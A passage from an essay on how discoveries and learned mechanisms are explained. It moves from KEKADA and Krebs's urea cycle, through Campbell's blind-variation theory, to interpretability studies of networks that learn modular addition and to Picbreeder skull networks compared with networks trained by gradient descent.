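The hypotheses come from a few general strategies. One is to change the apparatus to try to magnify the effect. Another is to test other substances of the same class to find the effect's scope. A third is to leave out one ingredient at a time to see which ones matter. KEKADA has 43 such rules of thumb, or heuristics, of which 28 apply to any science and 15 are specific to a field such as biochemistry.

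Kulkarni and Simon illustrate the program with a later discovery by Krebs. They gave it the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices, some background chemistry, and three reactions biochemists had proposed for removing nitrogen from amino acids. The program first tried to magnify the effect, without success. It then tested other amino acids, found that they also produced ammonia, and concluded that the effect was general. It could now use any amino acid to find out which of the three reactions was responsible, and it chose alanine because alanine is cheap and reacts readily. The results fitted the reaction that uses oxygen.

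Further tests showed that glutamic acid gave less of the expected product than the other amino acids. The program proposed adding arsenite, a poison that blocks some reactions, to test whether a side reaction was consuming the product. It predicted that the amount of ammonia would stay the same, but the ammonia also increased. One possible explanation was that another reaction normally consumed some of the ammonia. The next experiment combined ammonia with glutamic acid and yielded glutamine, which nobody had known to play any part in metabolism.

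KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of ordinary alcohol and the production of an electric current by magnetism. Kulkarni and Simon took many of the rules from Krebs, so their success in reproducing his results is not very surprising. The successes outside biochemistry are better evidence that the strategies are general. Together these runs are strong evidence against the idea that discovery depends on a flash of inspiration that nobody can analyse. Once someone has noticed ornithine's strange effect, fairly ordinary rules can lead to a mechanism.

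However, the program begins with the surprise that Krebs had to come across. He also did not always behave as the program does. According to *Krebs, Hans Adolf*, he had noticed in Freiburg that glutamic acid released unusually little ammonia, but he left Freiburg in June 1933, after the Nazis had dismissed him, and did not pursue the anomaly until the autumn of 1934. In between, he spent months on other questions without success. KEKADA would have turned to the glutamic acid at once. Kulkarni and Simon themselves say that scientists use many heuristics the program lacks, and that in its present form it would not make a good experimental scientist.

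The choice of cases is also a problem. Simon's theory rests on the methods of scientists who succeeded, and he acknowledged that nobody had studied the unproductive ones much. If unsuccessful scientists pursue surprises just as eagerly, doing so is part of how scientists work but does not explain why some of them make discoveries.

### What a notebook leaves out

A program that reaches Krebs's conclusion may have reached it differently than he did. The earlier cases had the same underdetermination, but the evidence here is better than a matching conclusion alone, because the program must also propose roughly the experiments Krebs did, in roughly the same order. In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Stephen Downes argues that this still doesn't show what went on in Krebs's mind.

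Psychologists studying how people solve problems often ask them to think aloud, or to report their thoughts immediately afterwards. Kulkarni and Simon treated Krebs's notebooks as reports of the second kind. Downes objects that scientists write up their notes at the end of a task, a day or even a week, and that they record results and procedures, not thoughts. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks, for instance, contain columns of figures and remarks such as "beautiful, publish this".

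Downes's other objection is that KEKADA represents a single investigator, although two people found the urea cycle. For much of the time, Henseleit did all the experiments and kept all the notes while Krebs worked on theory and other projects. ChemistryViews, a chemistry magazine, calls Henseleit an extremely talented experimentalist. Downes therefore thinks KEKADA is not a model of the actual discovery. He grants that somebody could write a program with two investigators who exchange results, so his objection applies to KEKADA and not to computer models in general.

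The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science reports that Holmes, Simon and the historian Gerd Graßhoff each investigated the urea case independently. Graßhoff's group wrote its own program, organised around rules for forming and testing causal hypotheses. Two groups built different programs based on the same discovery, which supports Downes's first objection. The notebooks rule out many accounts of how Krebs reasoned, but more than one still fits them.

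Watching scientists while they work is one way to get better evidence. In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States and recorded their weekly meetings, where scientists present and argue about new results. In 2004 Jonathan Fugelsang, Dunbar and their colleagues reported that 223 of the 417 results they had analysed were not what the scientists had predicted. The scientists at first blamed 88 per cent of these on a fault in the method. They became much more willing to change their theories when an unexpected result turned up again in later experiments.

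This makes surprise look like a less useful guide than it is in KEKADA. If more than half of all results are unexpected, a scientist who stopped to pursue each one would rarely finish anything. The harder task is to tell which surprises are worth pursuing, and the scientists Dunbar studied did this partly by repeating the experiment. Krebs's surprise was unusually easy to recognise because the effect was large and his method was reliable.

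Dunbar also counted the scientists' analogies. They made 99 in 16 meetings, and only two drew on anything outside biology. Usually they compared their gene or organism with a similar, better-understood one. When Dunbar later asked them how they had reached a conclusion, they had mostly forgotten the analogies that had helped them. Krebs may have had a helpful analogy too, since by early 1933 biochemists were widely discussing another closed circuit of reactions, one that might link the breakdown of carbohydrates, fats and amino acids. If he had it in mind when he thought of the ornithine cycle a year earlier, he may not have written it down or remembered it.

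### Blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a theory of the part of discovery that notebooks don't record. He argued that all genuine gains in knowledge, from the evolution of the eye to creative thought, come from blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a way to produce variations, a way to select among them consistently, and a way to preserve the ones selected. In thought, the variations are ideas that a person tries out mentally, and the person selects the ones that solve the problem.

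Biologists and philosophers often conflate two claims that the philosopher Michael Bradie separated in 1986. The first is that the brain, with its capacities for perceiving and reasoning, is a product of natural selection. Papineau relies on this claim, and hardly any scientist disputes it. The second is that theories develop by a process like natural selection, whether in one person's head or in a scientific community. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. Campbell held both, and he saw thought as one level in a hierarchy of selection processes.

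Everything depends on what "blind" means. Campbell did not mean "random". Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is not acting randomly, but the search is blind if the right key is no more likely to come early than late. He listed three conditions. The variations must be independent of the circumstances in which they occur. A correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one. And a new trial must not use the previous error to correct its direction. The central idea is that whether a trial would succeed makes no difference to whether it occurs:

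P(trial occurs | it would succeed) = P(trial occurs | it would fail)

The mutations in Thompson's evolving circuits met this condition, because his program flipped bits without regard to whether the flip would help the circuit tell the tones apart.

Whether a search is blind also depends on which set of trials one considers. Suppose 20 substances might affect the liver and only one does. Someone who tests them in an arbitrary order will need 10.5 tests on average, since the average for n candidates is (n + 1) ÷ 2. If chemical knowledge correctly narrows the list to 5, the average falls to 3. The order of tests within the 5 may still be blind, but the search as a whole is not, because chemical knowledge made it more likely that the right substance would be tested early.

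### Was Krebs guessing?

The experiment with ornithine comes closest to what Campbell had in mind. Krebs and Henseleit were trying one substance after another, and they had no idea that this one would work. But most of the substances were amino acids or products of carbohydrate metabolism, and biochemists already had good evidence that amino acids were connected with urea. The trial was therefore blind only within a set that had not been chosen blindly. Somebody may even have thought of ornithine because of its known connection with arginine and urea. In that case, the connection that made ornithine effective would also have made them more likely to try it, and the trial would not have been blind in Campbell's sense even though nobody foresaw the result.

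Their next steps clearly fail Campbell's conditions. They tested relatives of ornithine because ornithine had worked, and they used small quantities to find out whether ornithine was a donor or a catalyst. Each trial depended on the result of an earlier one. When Krebs wrote his equation, he looked for a route from ornithine to arginine in which the atoms balanced, which excluded almost every reaction he could have written. Citrulline was a good candidate for the intermediate because its composition lies between those of ornithine and arginine.

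A year later, in 1933, Krebs began the work that looks most like a blind search in his early career. He set out to test a large number of possible intermediates in the breakdown of carbohydrates and fats, to see which of them tissue slices would oxidise, though the theories of the time still influenced his choices. After ten or eleven months he had learned little that biochemists did not already know, and he gave up in December. One failure does not prove that blind search is useless, and in 1937 he did find the citric acid cycle, a discovery Holmes discusses in *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus*. But Krebs made faster progress on urea, where he used each result to decide what to try next.

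The philosopher Paul Thagard made the general objection in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980). Scientists form hypotheses to solve the problem in front of them, whereas mutations do not occur because an organism needs them. He also found a difference in selection, since scientists choose between theories by general standards, such as how much a theory explains and how simply. Krebs, for example, accepted his cycle because it made sense of all his results at once, before he had found any of the missing intermediates. Thagard found another difference in transmission, since a good theory can spread to a whole community without anyone having to reproduce.

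Campbell had anticipated the objection about hypotheses. He agreed that people use knowledge to shorten their searches, but argued that the knowledge itself had come from earlier blind variation and selection. On this view, Krebs knew that amino acids matter because earlier chemists had tried many things and kept what worked. This may be true, but the question was how Krebs used his knowledge. Campbell replaced a theory of that working process with a theory of the process that generated the knowledge. He also claimed that any such shortcut contains further blind variation, which would answer the objection if someone found the hidden trials.

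Maria Kronfeldner reviewed the debate in a 2010 paper, *Darwinian "blind" hypothesis formation revisited*. She thinks much of the confusion comes from mixing up three properties. A variation is undirected if its causes are unrelated to the factors that would make it succeed, which is the sense of "blind" that matters in evolutionary biology. It is random if chance produces it, and unjustified if nobody yet has adequate grounds for believing it. New hypotheses are usually unjustified, but calling them blind for that reason is trivial, because even a very well-informed guess is unjustified until somebody checks it. She concludes that scientists' hypotheses are guided. Most of them fail, but that does not make them blind, because guidance can be fallible.

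The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has defended Campbell for decades, and his later papers meet part of this criticism by treating blindness as a matter of degree. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the person comes up with the idea is p, its usefulness is u, and v is how far the person knows beforehand how useful it will be. He then defines how "sighted" the idea is, and how creative:

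sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

The lower an idea's sightedness, the blinder it is. If we guess that ornithine had a p of 0.1, a u of 1 and a v of 0.1, its sightedness is 0.01 and its creativity 0.81, which seems about right for a lucky addition that opened up the whole problem. The cycle itself is harder to score. For weeks Krebs could not see the connection, which suggests a low p. But when the idea came, he was almost certain at once that it was correct, and if that certainty counts towards v, the step that made him famous gets a low score for creativity. Simonton can reply that v should cover only what Krebs knew before he had the idea, but nobody can read p or v from a notebook.

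Simonton's claim that the most creative ideas are low in sightedness is also largely true by definition, because a high p or v lowers creativity and raises sightedness whatever happens in people's heads. His better argument is that creative people often go down blind alleys and come back, which they would not do if they could see where they were going. He found this pattern in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, where later versions were not steadily closer to the finished painting. Krebs's wasted months in 1933 fit the argument too. But false starts show only that foresight is imperfect, which Kronfeldner accepts. They would support Campbell's original claim only if the direction people took were unrelated to where the answer lay.

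Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about what "blind" means. Campbell's critics and defenders agree that Krebs used what he knew, could not be sure what would work, and discarded what didn't. Most of his trials were not blind in the strict sense that mutations are. They were blind if the word means only that he lacked certainty, but then the comparison with natural selection tells us very little about how he thought.

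### Selection that produces selection

A process does not have to pass its own character on to what it produces, so a brain made by blind variation and selection does not have to work that way itself. Campbell's theory naturally appeals to anyone who has just accepted that the brain evolved, because it seems reasonable that a brain would work like the process that made it. But natural selection gave the desert ant, for example, a method of keeping a running sum of its journey, and the ant uses that sum to compute the way back to its nest instead of generating random directions and keeping the successful ones.

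Natural selection does sometimes produce another selection process, and immunology shows how scientists find this out. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling suggested that an antibody gets its shape by folding itself around a foreign molecule, much as plaster takes the shape of a mould. In 1957 Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body makes a huge variety of immune cells in advance, each with its own antibody, and that an invader causes only the matching cells to multiply. Under both theories the immune system had evolved and would protect the body, so neither fact could help anyone choose between them. In 1958 Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg ran an experiment that could. They injected rats with two kinds of bacteria, examined single cells, and found that each cell made antibodies against one kind or the other and never both, as Burnet's theory predicted. Later work confirmed that immune cells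 vary blindly and that infection selects among them.

To establish something similar about Krebs, we would need a record of the ideas he considered between February and April 1932, including the ones he rejected before writing anything down. We could then see whether the rejected ideas were scattered in all directions or clustered around the answer. But the notebooks record which substances he and Henseleit added to the liver and how much urea it produced.

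## Networks trained to add on a clock face

Researchers who train a small neural network can keep a much fuller record than Krebs's notebooks, because they choose the task and the data and can save every weight at every stage of training. The networks they have studied most closely perform modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 is 13 and the hours start again after 12. On a clock numbered from 0 to p − 1, adding a and b gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

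A group led by Neel Nanda found that a network that had learned this task used neither of two methods that could have worked: storing every answer in a table, or adding the numbers and subtracting p when the total is too large, as most people would.

### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add on a clock face with 113 numbers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. A transformer first turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A step called attention then combines information from the different inputs, and a layer of ordinary units processes the result. This network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

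Tom Lieberum, one of the group, noticed that the values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. Nanda then worked out from the weights what the waves were doing:

1. The embedding turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes.
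2. The attention step and the layer of units combine the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The last weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its peak of 1 when c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the number 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.866 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which are the values for 30°, the angle of 1 o'clock. No separate step is needed to subtract 12, because cosines and sines repeat after every full turn.

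Using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. These are the scores for 10 + 3 with k = 1 and with k = 5, where each hour is 150°:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answer, and with both it scores 1 higher. On a clock with 113 numbers, the gap with a single frequency would be about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

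Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error increased greatly. When they removed everything else, the error fell by 70 per cent. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing each of these units' outputs with its formula raised the error by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Finally, they deleted the ten signals that the last weights used to compute the answer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

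Other groups have found the same circular arrangement of numbers so often that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, who found related circuitry in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained on much more than addition. The model uses this circuitry for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

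### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda's method requires the network to multiply cosines and sines, and the attention step is well suited to this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks with normal attention and others with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings. Both kinds learned to add perfectly on a clock with 59 numbers.

Zhong and colleagues called Nanda's method the Clock. They concluded that the networks with constant attention used a different method, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15° clockwise from 12, and doubling this angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint's direction is always either the average of the two angles or its opposite, and doubling gives the right answer either way. All pairs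 with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle into slices.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. This weakness shows up in the scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

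The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. A single circle gave the right answer only 32.8 per cent of the time, so the network used several circles that failed on different pairs.

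They then varied the attention gradually from constant to normal. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched only when the attention was closer to normal. Every network in this comparison had perfect accuracy, so performance on the task underdetermined the method. The architecture was a much better guide to the method than the task was, because a network that cannot easily multiply is unlikely to use a method that depends on multiplication.

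Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that met Zhong's strict standard for a circle. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study.

### One strategy or two?

Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of one strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose the clock has 15 numbers. If the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13. An answer that meets both conditions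 must be 8, the only number in both groups.

A clock with 59 numbers has no exact groups of this kind, because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks instead use approximate groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each unit in the first layer responds to one such group, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the clock's size is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. When they trained networks on clocks of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to that logarithm.

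They wrongly guessed at first, from the mathematics of the task, that networks trained on non-prime clocks would use the exact theorem. Early results seemed to support this, but the networks often learned only one frequency that divided p evenly, alongside others that did not, and the units behaved much the same in both cases. The guess was still useful because it led to the approximate version.

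In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of trained networks, treating all the units with the same frequency as one group. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong's team had published, and found that its first layer of units received the same disc of midpoints as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong described it, could exist in theory but does not occur naturally. The disagreement is substantive, because they deny that these networks take the step that gave the Clock its name.

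If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the attention setting matters much less than it seemed to in 2023, though the two kinds of network still differed slightly but measurably. A third kind, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, forms a torus (a ring-shaped surface) instead of a disc. They point out that the disc is a flattened version of the torus, so all three kinds belong to one family. We might therefore be able to predict the family from the task, while the architecture determines which member of it appears. But researchers identified the family by examining many finished networks, and nobody had deduced it from how the networks were trained.

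### Deriving the waves

The best evidence that training can explain a method comes from a mathematical proof. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks settle on waves when other solutions would fit the data equally well. Their answer depends on a penalty for large weights, which engineers commonly add to the error during training. Because of the penalty, a network does best by separating right answers from wrong ones as widely as it can with small weights. The gap is called the margin:

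margin = the smallest value, over all pairs (a, b), of (score of the right answer − highest score of a wrong answer)

Doubling every weight would widen the margin without changing any answer, so Morwani and colleagues compared networks whose weights have the same total size. They proved that in any such network with the largest possible margin, each unit uses exactly one frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears somewhere in the network.

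A simplified calculation shows why each unit specialises in one frequency. A unit has three sets of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and each set can be written as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. The unit's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum with one term per frequency, which is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets. The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a unit uses only one frequency, with a strength of 1 in each set, the total is 1. If it divides the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of 0.71.

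The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network has a single layer of at least 4(p − 1) units, and each unit squares its input.
- The training data include every possible pair.
- The penalty uses an unusual measure of size, which cubes the size of each unit's weights before adding them up.
- The penalty is vanishingly small, and training finds the best possible solution.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with the squared units and the special penalty. These networks came close to the theoretical maximum, and each unit had almost exactly one frequency. In networks with a more common type of unit and the ordinary penalty, a typical unit had about 90 per cent of its strength in one frequency. The result therefore seems to hold approximately outside the conditions of the proof.

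Morwani and colleagues present their derivation as an explanation of what Nanda's group had already found, a result they call unexpected. This weakens the case that someone who knew about the training could have foreseen the method. The theorem also doesn't describe Nanda's own network very well. On a clock with 113 numbers it requires all 56 frequencies, and that network used five. McCracken and colleagues found that single-layer networks like those in the theorem do use all the frequencies, but that networks with another layer or a trainable embedding use only a handful. They do not know why these additions reduce the number.

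Later researchers have tried to work forwards from the training. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from statistics that can be calculated before training begins. For each first number, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. If the first number is 3, every second number b goes with the answer b + 3, so the table describes a shift of three places. Waves are the patterns that keep their form under every such shift, since a shifted wave is the same wave with a different starting point. Wang and colleagues show that training therefore acts on each frequency almost separately while the weights are still small. Their calculation also implies that the network needs units with a curved response near zero, and networks whose units lacked this curvature generalised badly.

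They then applied the method to XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). The calculation predicts from the training data that the network's weights will form Hadamard patterns, which jump between two values instead of rising and falling smoothly, and trained networks developed these patterns. The prediction was only a modest advance, though, because Morwani and colleagues had already proved a general theorem about such operations that gives the same patterns for XOR. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation covers only the largest influences on the weights and may not hold throughout training.

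The frequencies a particular network uses depend on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network, the frequencies compete within each unit. The winner is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's input and output weights. It is harder to predict which frequencies will survive in a network as a whole. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues) found that frequencies were more likely to survive if they started strong or grew quickly in the first few training steps, but neither measure reliably identified the survivors.

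In this very simple case, knowing how a network was produced greatly narrows down the algorithms it might have learned, but only if we know the architecture, the penalty and the starting weights as well as the task. Someone who used all of this to train an identical network would still have to find out how it worked, as Thompson had to with his circuit.

### The delayed jump

Nanda's group set out to explain grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy during training that Alethea Power and colleagues first reported and named in 2022. A network learning modular addition soon gets every training example right but fails on nearly all other pairs, which suggests that it has memorised the answers. Much later, it suddenly begins to answer the unseen pairs correctly. In Nanda's main experiment, this happened after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

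To see what was happening before the jump, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints with two measurements. In one, they kept only the five frequencies that the finished network used, to see how well these could do the task alone. In the other, they removed those five and tested the network on its training data, to see how far it still relied on memorised answers. The results divide the training into three phases:

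| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples and does not use the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The five frequencies gradually take over from memorisation | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remains of the memorised answers disappear | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The network developed its method gradually over thousands of epochs, though somebody watching only its answers would have thought that it found the method suddenly. At epoch 9,000 it still failed the test, but it already contained most of the mechanism it later used to pass.

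The penalty on weights seems to drive the change. Nanda's networks did not grok without it or some similar restraint. Once a network has memorised its examples, it can reduce its error very little further, but it can still reduce its weights, and the wave method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Varma and colleagues developed this idea in 2023. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the wave method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. With few enough examples, memorisation should therefore need the smaller weights. Varma and colleagues made two new predictions from this: a network that had already grokked would stop generalising if they trained it further on a small enough set of examples, and some networks would generalise only partly when the two methods needed weights of similar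 size. Experiments confirmed both. The predictions came from reasoning about how the networks were produced, but they concerned which of two known solutions a network would adopt, not what the solutions were.

Nanda and colleagues did not find the method from the checkpoints alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive their measurements from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have tracked the five frequencies before they knew which five to look for. They also say that their measurements cannot predict when a jump will occur.

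### Saphra's case for studying training

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra thinks researchers rely too heavily on finished networks. In The Gradient, she uses the term "interpretability creationism" for explaining a trained model without considering how it developed. She mainly worries that some of what researchers find inside a model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. A structure may have helped early in training and then lost its function, or it may have been a side effect all along.

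Her best example is in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Networks that classify images often contain units that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers prevented these units from forming during training, the networks performed better, which suggests that a network doesn't need them to recognise cats.

Saphra thinks that interventions on the finished network are not enough to separate the working parts from the leftovers. If switching off a unit makes a model worse at French, the unit may be responsible for French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts. An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically. The training history can provide a further check, because a structure that is responsible for an ability should appear at about the same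 time as the ability. Saphra describes a language model that improved rapidly at some difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed.

The networks that add on a clock face support part of her argument. The embedding in Nanda's network contained a strong sixth frequency that the later parts hardly used, so someone who looked only at the embedding would have counted one frequency too many. Zhong's Pizza network had six clear circles in its embedding, but three of them were enough for 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7 per cent. In both cases researchers found the little-used parts by studying the finished network, though its training history would help to explain why those parts are there. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the three extra circles formed early to cover pairs on which the main circles failed, and that the penalty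 on weights later made them nearly irrelevant. Checkpoints could show whether this is true, much as an ancestor of Thompson's circuit showed how its response to frequency began.

In one case from Saphra's own research, finished networks were not enough to decide between two explanations. Her co-authors had trained a text classifier many times from different random starting points, and the resulting models fell into distinct clusters. A model's cluster predicted how well it would handle new kinds of text. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions, which they could not easily leave through small adjustments to their weights. But the models in the worse cluster might just have been slow, and would join the better cluster if training continued. The finished models were consistent with both explanations. When the team examined checkpoints, they found that models near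 the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported their suspicion. Some other models did move to the better cluster, so both explanations were partly right.

She does not claim that history can replace other methods. Causal claims need interventions, she writes, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics themselves. Claims based on watching a model train may therefore need experiments too. Researchers can also establish some simple facts from the finished model alone, such as which units respond to a certain property of the input. She proposes that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. This is often impossible for large commercial models, because the companies that train them rarely release earlier checkpoints.

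## Two networks that draw the same skull

Every network in the clock-face experiments learned by gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two networks that were produced differently but output the same picture of a skull. People bred one network on a website by choosing pictures they liked, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the result. The two networks draw the skull in very different ways.

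### Breeding pictures

The website, Picbreeder, let visitors breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced the next 15 by mutating the parents' networks. Visitors could publish their pictures, and others could continue breeding from them. Some people arrived with a particular image in mind, but the site as a whole had no target. The skull appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

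Each picture comes from its own small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes in the position of a point (how far across it is, how far up, and how far from the centre) and outputs the colour of that point. Running it on every point draws the whole picture. Some units apply a sine function, which makes repeating patterns, and others apply a bell-shaped curve, which makes symmetrical ones:

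output = 2e^(−x²) − 1

This gives the same value, 0.56, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units depend on horizontal position only through this unit, what they add to the picture will be the same on the left and right. Breeding began with tiny networks, and mutations changed their weights and occasionally added a unit or a connection.

### Fractured and factored

Breeding gave the skull network irregular connections, and gradient descent got stuck when Kumar and colleagues tried to train new weights for them. They therefore rewrote the bred network as an equivalent one with regular layers. They gave a second network the same layers and types of unit, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at all 65,536 points.

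These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) also has a value at every point, so its values can be plotted as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks of fine detail, and none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetrical.

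Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight changes how far the mouth is open and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that don't match any recognisable feature.

They describe the trained network as fractured and entangled. A representation, the internal patterns a network uses to encode something, is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, as when separate units draw the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if features that should vary independently affect each other. The bred skull comes close to the opposite ideal, a unified, factored representation that encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

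The other two images in the comparison, a butterfly and an apple, show the same contrast. Changing a single weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained network, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

Kumar and colleagues examined only three of the thousands of images that people bred, and they judged the hidden units by eye. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, trying to show both networks at their best while keeping the examples typical. But they published the complete set for all three images, so readers can check the selection. They also cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues, which found that well-factored networks were common on Picbreeder.

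Two further checks support the contrast. Networks with only the standard type of unit, which turns negative sums into zero, were also fractured after training. The second check tested whether the trained network might be well organised in a way that single units don't show, since a feature can be spread over several units. Kumar and colleagues changed groups of weights together in random directions, and the bred skull still changed in orderly ways while the trained one fell apart.

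Testing the networks by changing their weights favours the one from Picbreeder, however. Every picture a Picbreeder visitor saw came from a mutated network, so a parent whose mutations produced coherent new pictures gave the visitor more to choose from. Breeding therefore favoured networks that still drew coherent pictures after mutation. Gradient descent scored only the picture, so it did not reward a network for drawing a skull that could wink when a weight changed.

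### Was it the breeding or the target?

The two processes differ in several ways at once. One used mutation, had no target and grew its network, while the other used gradient descent, had a target and started with a full-size network. An older experiment added a target but kept the evolutionary method. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the site's own software, replacing the human visitors with a formula that scored resemblance to the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation, ten times as many as a visitor saw, and could last for 30,000 generations.

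| Target | Successful runs, out of 20 | Generations: original, then average of successful runs | Connections: original, then average of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1, then 3,774 | 5, then 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12, then 3,500 | 7, then 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12, then 4,840 | 16, then 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | 57 |

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures by noting that an image's ancestors usually look nothing like it. Scoring images by their resemblance to a skull would eliminate the doughnut. It also rewards small local corrections, each adding a little structure, so the network becomes a collection of patches.

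The failure to produce a second skull is weaker evidence than it seems, because any particular image is an unlikely outcome of breeding. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch. The sizes of the successful networks are more informative, since they show that a target can lead to wasteful networks without gradient descent. But the successful runs lasted far longer than the original breeding, and the software keeps adding structure, so the additional generations might explain some of the extra size. Size is also only an indirect sign of fracture.

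### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

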